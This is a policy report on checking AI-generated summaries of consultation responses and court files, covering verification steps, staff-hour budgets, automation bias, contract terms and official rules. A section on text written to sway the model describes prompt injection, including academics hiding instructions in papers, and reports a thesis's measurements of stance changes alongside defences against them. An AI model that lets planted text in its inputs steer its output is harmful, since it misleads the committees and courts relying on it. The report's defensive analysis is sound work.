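Checking who sent a submission is better than checking how it reads. A confirmation message makes it harder to send thousands of submissions under invented names, and people can still draft theirs however they like. The US comment website also uses a test meant to confirm that the sender is human, but any such test needs an alternative for people who can't complete it because of a disability.

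Whether it matters who wrote a submission also depends on its content. Staff can check a claim that two laws conflict by reading the laws, so it doesn't matter whether a chatbot wrote the claim. But "I waited nine months for a wheelchair" is evidence only if somebody did, and staff should contact the sender before a committee relies on it.

Chatbots can also make duplicate submissions harder to detect. If the campaign against the shopping bill had a chatbot reword its template 9,000 times, software that compares wording might count them as 9,000 distinct texts. Theme mapping should still find the same three arguments, which is a good reason to report distinct arguments instead of distinct texts.

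### Text written to sway the model

A language model receives its instructions and the submissions as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow the instructions and treat the submissions as material to summarise, but nothing in the basic procedure guarantees that it will. A submission containing text addressed to the model can therefore change how the model summarises the other submissions, which computer scientists call prompt injection. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), notes that academics have hidden such text in papers to influence AI-written reviews. No court case involving such text appears to be on record, although litigants have an obvious motive to try it.

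Gudiño-Rosero measured the effect using opinions from a British experiment, in which groups of three to six people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A model wrote a statement of each group's shared view. He then replaced one person's opinion with a planted text and checked whether the statement's stance changed. He tested several defences on a small model from Meta, adding them one at a time:

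| Defences | Statements whose stance changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspected planted texts | 47.7% |
| The filter, with opinions turned into structured data | 41.6% |
| Both, with the model trained to tally views before writing | 20.2% |

The filter caught 99.3% of the planted texts, yet the stance still changed in nearly half of the cases. Much of the 57.9% may therefore come from the model's poor counting rather than the planted text. That would also fit the finding that all seven models tested were most easily swayed when the group had no clear majority. The full set of defences also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything.

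These results are more relevant to a court file with four briefs than to a consultation with 20,000 letters, where one text is a tiny part of the input. The models tested were also small, and the strongest current ones may be less affected. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on a real court file or consultation.

Institutions can limit the damage from hidden instructions by having the model read each submission separately and fill in fixed fields, such as the submission's stance and the change it seeks. Ordinary software then does the counting. An instruction planted in one submission may corrupt that submission's record but can't alter the others. This protection is weaker if the model later drafts the summary from the full submissions, so it should draft from the records instead.

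Staff can also run the summary several times with a suspect item and several times without it. Removing one letter out of 10,000 should make almost no difference, so if it changes which side appears to be ahead, somebody should read that letter. In a court file, leaving out the defendant's brief will remove the defendant's arguments from the summary, but it shouldn't make the plaintiff's witnesses sound more reliable.

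People should read the outliers, such as submissions that have nothing to do with the bill or whose labels make no sense. They should compare the page as the sender laid it out with the text the software extracted from it. A filter shouldn't delete anything by itself, because a submission to an inquiry on AI might quote planted text as an example. If a submission contains both planted text and a real argument, staff can remove the planted text from the model's copy, keep the argument and record what they did.

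## Setting up checks that people can carry out

No committee office or court has enough staff to run every useful check on every summary. An office or court can choose a few checks that catch different faults, put them in order and set aside hours for each. Staff who start planning the checks after the summary arrives will usually have no time left to run them.

### Agreeing on a plan before the first run

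The evaluation plan by Sarah Davies, Clerk Assistant of the UK House of Commons, has eight points for the people involved in a project to settle before it starts. In April 2026 Parliament was trying out this kind of plan in each area of its digital work. Davies wants to see whether it exposes misunderstandings early and curbs optimism. Four of the points are well suited to agreeing on how to check a summary.

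| What Davies's plan asks | What the group could also settle |
|---|---|
| How much time do staff have, and when will they be busy or away? | Who reads the sample, and in which week |
| When do we lock things in, and how might the project end? | The error level at which people take over |
| What will we tell everyone about the project and its cost? | What the institution will publish about its method |
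| Where might we disagree, and what is Plan B? | Who would do the work by hand, and how long it would take |

The other points include who leads the project and how long it might take.

### Seven steps

#### Fix the model and the instructions

Staff record the exact model version, its settings, the instructions and the input files, and change nothing until the summary is finished. This guards against unintended changes. Davies reports that an early attempt to use Copilot in Parliament's contact centre faltered when it inexplicably began answering in French. Few people would notice a subtler change, such as a model answering "partly supports" slightly more often.

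Staff should record the model version and the instructions they used, and save the output, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. The Department for Transport found that minor changes to its instructions affected CAT's results, and it had to rework and retest the instructions whenever it changed or upgraded the model. Keeping these records takes a few hours. Staff can't rerun a summary on the same version if the supplier withdraws it, and the records don't protect against instructions that were wrong from the start.

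#### Link every claim to its source

Links to sources help readers catch fabrications, but a model that writes first and looks for support afterwards is more likely to attach a claim to a real quotation that doesn't support it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, designed with judges and research attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, that selects the quotations first. The model picks them from the case file, and ordinary software discards any it can't find in the original. The model then writes its explanation using the quotations that are left.

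A reader can follow a link in a minute or two. This check fails when a quotation is genuine but misleading out of context, and it can't reveal a point that the summary leaves out.

#### Read a random sample before seeing the output

Two or more people read some of the original responses, write down the points they find, and then label them using the approved list of themes, all before they look at the machine's labels. This catches omissions, wrong labels and gaps in the list, and it avoids the anchoring that probably raised Consult's scores. If two people read some of the same responses, staff can also see how often people disagree, which is the fair standard for judging the machine.

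This is one of the most expensive steps. It can fail if the readers are careless or see the machine's results early. DSIT says Consult was designed to let officials look at interim results while a consultation is still open, so the readers would need to not look at these until they had finished. A sample of a few hundred responses will also miss most points that only one or two people made.

#### Run a second, different system

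A second system can catch the first one's mistakes unless it makes the same ones, so it should come from another company or, better, work in a different way, as a keyword search does. Running it costs little, but reading every case where the two systems disagree could take weeks, so staff should decide beforehand how many to read and pick those at random. The Department for Transport also suggests running CAT several times and using disagreements between the runs to find responses that need an expert, though it hasn't tested this yet.

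#### Let people correct the result

Courts can ask the parties to confirm a summary of their evidence. Similarly, a committee can send each person the labels on their submission: "We recorded that you oppose clause 4 because of its cost. Reply if this is wrong." The person who wrote the submission knows what it meant, so this catches AI misreadings that staff would also make.

The cost of this check depends on how many people reply. Most replies will come from organisations and people with time to spare, so their corrections can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

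DSIT's record for Consult lists no appeals process, because the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. But if the tool counts someone's objection as support, that person has a reason to complain, even though no one has made a decision about them personally.

#### Publish the method

The institution publishes the instructions, the list of themes, the model version, the sample results and the number of submissions that no person read. Outsiders can then spot slanted instructions, such as the uneven rules in the New Zealand prompts. Publishing takes less than a day if staff have kept good records. They should publish after the submission deadline so that nobody can tailor a submission to the instructions. The step fails if nobody outside the institution has the time or knowledge to check the material.

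#### Decide when people take over

Staff should set the error level at which they will redo the work by hand before anyone compares the sample with the machine's output. If they set it after seeing the result, they can easily find reasons to accept whatever error rate they found, even 12%.

Suppose they decide that no more than 10% of responses may contain a serious mistake, such as the wrong stance or a missed main point. In a sample of 600, the limit should be lower than 60 responses with serious mistakes, because a tool whose true error rate is exactly 10% would have 60 or fewer about half the time. With a limit of 47, that tool would pass less than one time in 20, and a tool with a true error rate of 6% would still pass about 98% of the time.

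If a summary fails the check and one theme causes most of the mistakes, people can redo that theme alone instead of starting again. A separate rule should cover points that would change a clause of the bill. If the readers find even one that the machine missed, staff should search all the submissions for that point.

This step fails when an institution can't redo the work. Redoing 20,000 responses at two minutes each takes 667 hours, or more than four weeks for four people. An institution that can't spare the staff will be tempted to ignore its own error limit. It would do better to print the error rate on the first page and describe the counts as rough.

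### A budget for 20,000 responses

Suppose a consultation asks one question and gets 20,000 responses. Checking every machine label at 19 seconds per response, the median in the Pathways to Work trial, would take about 106 hours. Reading 600 of the responses from scratch, at two minutes each, would take 20 hours.

The first figure is probably too low because 19 seconds is a median, and the Incubator for AI reports that 22% of reviews in that trial took a minute or longer. If those averaged 90 seconds, the next 28% averaged 35 and the fastest half averaged 10, the mean would be about 35 seconds and the total about 192 hours. Some of the long reviews may have included breaks, since the software only recorded the time between one response and the next. The Incubator for AI's *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a median of 23 seconds for the Scottish trial, which would make the total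 128 hours even without allowing for slow reviews.

Two minutes per response seems realistic for someone reading without the machine's list of themes. CAT's users, who had that list in front of them, took an average of 160 minutes to review themes against 100 responses, or 96 seconds each.

The rest of the procedure takes more hours. Except for the 600 fresh readings, the quantities below are guesses that each institution should replace with its own figures.

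| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the model, settings and instructions | | 3 |
| Following the links in the summary | 40 claims at 3 minutes | 2 |
| Reading responses afresh | 600 at 2 minutes | 20 |
| Second person reading some of the same responses | 100 at 2 minutes | 3 |
| Examining differences from the machine's labels | 150 at 2 minutes | 5 |
| Reading disagreements between two systems | 300 at 1 minute | 5 |
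| Handling corrections from submitters | 400 at 3 minutes | 20 |
| Writing up and publishing the method | | 6 |
| Total | | 64 |

Even with all of this, the procedure takes 42 hours less than the low estimate for checking every label. Staff could use those hours to read another 1,260 responses in full, from the themes that were weak in the sample.

Checking every label has the advantage of correcting thousands of individual mistakes, which the fresh readings mostly just measure. But reviewers who have seen the machine's labels can't provide an independent error rate, so an institution that can do only one of the two should choose the fresh readings. The 600 readings also give a 95% chance of finding any particular point that one person in 200 made.

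The Department for Transport makes a formal review of CAT's labels optional and prefers that people spend their time on the list of themes and the final report. The list matters more than the labels, but CAT's F1 score of 0.75 in the blind evaluation is low enough to justify spending 20 hours reviewing the labels too.

The checks take more staff time as the number of questions grows. With ten questions, the fresh readings would take 200 hours and checking every label would take more than 1,000. Staff might then do fresh readings only for the three or four questions that could change the decision.

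### Whether human review works

All these steps depend on people noticing mistakes. Keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, as Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee those algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and gives a false sense of security. He thinks an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

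#### Evidence for Green's argument

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, much as Consult's reviewers did. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Part of the remedy is better design. If accepting a label takes one click, removing it or adding another should too.

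Judges' use of algorithmic advice can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions in response to a risk assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A court that tests how its judges use AI summaries in the first month may therefore learn little about how they will use them in the second year, and should repeat the test.

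Rules on human review also rarely set a minimum time. Ascher and Lewis note that DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal for deregulation. They argue that an agency that rubber-stamps such a proposal has abandoned its duty to deliberate.

#### Replies to Green

Many studies of automation bias tested people who had little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks that fitted their jobs. When studies did find bias in such specialists, it was much weaker.

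Trained people may also resist bad advice better. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public did identification tasks with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Even at the cadets' rate, a reviewer who sees 1,000 obvious mistakes would accept 83 of them.

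The best evidence from a court task is the Los Angeles study by Worledge and colleagues of default judgments, which a court may grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to notice a mistake.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed debt cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim was too old. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI tool's recommendation on each requirement with quotations from the file. The helped students were about 26% faster, and they were also more accurate:

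| Who decided | Average accuracy over the seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| AI tool alone | 93% |
| Students with the AI tool | 94% |

Students who had the tool's help caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. They ended up only about one percentage point ahead of the tool, so they must also have overruled it on some points where it was right.

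This result is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee such tools, but the task was unusually easy to check. Each requirement had a yes-or-no answer, and most of the reasons for the answer had a quotation beside them. A judge reading a summary of testimony has no list of requirements to work through, so the result is better evidence that people can check claims than that they can find omissions. Six of the cases in the test had a serious gap in the record of who owned the debt, and students found half of those gaps whether or not they had the tool.

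The study also found problems in the court's existing human review, which was done without AI. Research attorneys there have an average of four minutes for a case file of about 55 pages, or roughly four seconds a page. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. This supports Green's view that a rule requiring review is not enough, but it also shows why a court might reasonably want the tool. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so nobody yet knows how well the tool would work at the court's usual pace.

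#### Testing the reviewers

An institution can plant mistakes to test how many its reviewers notice. Suppose staff deliberately mislabel 50 of the 1,000 responses that a reviewer is about to check, and she corrects 30. She catches about 60% of such mistakes. If the tool had mislabelled 2,000 of the 20,000 responses, reviewers like her would leave about 800 wrong.

The planted labels take 19 seconds each and add only 16 minutes to her work. As with planted court filings, the planted mistakes should resemble real ones, and staff need a private list of them. It is only fair to tell reviewers that some checks will include planted labels. Knowing this may make them more careful, though perhaps only for a while.

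### How an institution loses the ability to check

To check a sample properly, staff need to know how to work out what a submitter wants, and they learn this by reading many submissions. Once a tool does the first reading, new staff see mostly its labels and selected quotations. If a team of ten replaces two people a year, after five years it may have nobody who has sorted consultation responses by hand. The measured error rate might still look fine, because the people measuring it would have learned what a correct answer looks like from the tool's output.

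About two-thirds of the people who used CAT in its live trials already had experience of this kind of analysis. The Department for Transport also trained users in how researchers label text by hand, which the users found helpful. So the good results from those trials depended partly on skills people had learned without CAT.

The simplest protection is to divide the fresh readings among staff. If eight people split the 600 responses, each reads 75, which takes two and a half hours. Managers should take a share, since they decide whether to trust the results. A department can also handle its smallest consultations entirely by hand. One with 50 responses takes less than two hours to read, so AI can't save much time on it. In a court, a law clerk could write one memo in ten without AI, and the judge could compare it with the tool's version.

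Someone also has to be able to update the tool when the law changes. Worledge and colleagues mention that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, meaning second-hand evidence. If the court relied on the tool, such a change could require new instructions and new tests. A judge might put off a sensible change because nobody at the court knew how to update and test the tool.

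#### Contract terms

When a company supplies the tool, the institution needs three rights in the contract.

1. Access to the logs. These should show every instruction, input and output, with the date and the model version. New York's state courts log what users type into the approved Microsoft tools and what the tools answer, and keep both for audits, according to Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*. He considers records such as prompt logs and draft histories the best evidence of how someone used AI. The contract should also let the institution publish the instructions, which would avoid a dispute like the one over Public Voice's prompts in New Zealand.

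2. Notice of model changes. The notice should be long enough for staff to run their test again, and the old version should stay available until they finish. The second test costs much less than the first because staff can reuse their labels for the 600 responses. They should add some new responses each time, since a supplier that keeps adjusting a tool to the same 600 will score better on those than on anything else.

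3. The right to test. Staff should be free to plant mistakes, try hidden instructions, compare the tool with a competitor's and publish what they find.

A supplier may not be able to promise all of this, because its tool often depends on another company's model. Learned Hand's tool for judges, for example, runs on models from three companies. The contract should at least require the supplier to pass on any notice it receives. Building a tool in-house solves only part of the problem. The UK government wrote Consult and has published its code, but DSIT's record lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's servers. Officials control the instructions but not how long that model stays available.

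### What official rules require

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it as a set of general, non-technical suggestions. The judiciary in England and Wales updated its AI guidance for judges in April 2025, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. California's court rule on generative AI does not bind litigants, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025). The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, has published voluntary guidelines for its members. DSIT's record for Consult follows a British government standard for describing algorithms that public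 bodies use.

| Rules | Checking | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Users should review and independently verify all AI output | Users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom |
| England and Wales | Judges must check AI-supplied information before relying on it | Judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work |
| California | Courts' policies must require reasonable steps to verify output and correct errors | Required when a public document consists entirely of AI output |
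| Inter-Parliamentary Union | Human oversight, as a principle | Transparency, as a principle |
| UK record for Consult | Officials review the output before using it in a report | Covers the model, purpose, test results and risks |

The rules for courts all require a person to check what AI produces, but none of them appears to set an error limit or a way to look for omissions. A judge could follow every link in a summary, confirm that each sentence is true, and reasonably believe that she had verified all the output, without knowing anything about a page the summary left out. If she took "independently verify" to include completeness, she would have to read the whole file, and the summary would save her little time. A rule could solve this by requiring someone to check the summary against a list of important facts drawn from the file.

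The federal guidance also cautions against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI, and encourages courts to define which tasks staff may use approved tools for. But the courts declined to share the text when Bloomberg Government reported on it in December 2025, so litigants could not see in detail what judges had been told to check.

Some judges have added their own rules. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI to write timelines, requires his staff to get his approval for every new tool and to check all AI-generated content in a legal database. The database check should catch invented cases, but it can't show that a summary leaves out part of a witness's testimony.

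New York's court policy, in force since October 2025, requires judges and staff to take three courses before using generative AI and allows them to use only approved tools. Lebovits reports that the court system has removed ChatGPT from the approved list and blocks it on court-owned devices. These rules protect confidential information and give staff some training, but they don't measure whether a summary is accurate.

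The Consult record is the most informative of these documents. It gives the model's name and version, describes each stage of the process, and includes test results in which the tool did slightly worse than people. It also discloses legal concerns about using AI while making sure officials properly read and consider every response. But it dates from May 2025 and describes a tool in early development with a few test users, and by 2026 Consult had supported 38 live consultations. The record also covers only the tool in general. Someone who responded to a particular consultation would need a record for that consultation, with the theme list, the error rate in the sample and the number of responses nobody read.

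Courts could give parties the right to ask whether AI summarised their evidence and who checked the summary against the file. The Caribbean Court of Justice can already ask litigants similar questions. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that litigants there don't have to disclose AI use in every case, but if the court asks, they should disclose it and explain how they confirmed that the output was accurate.
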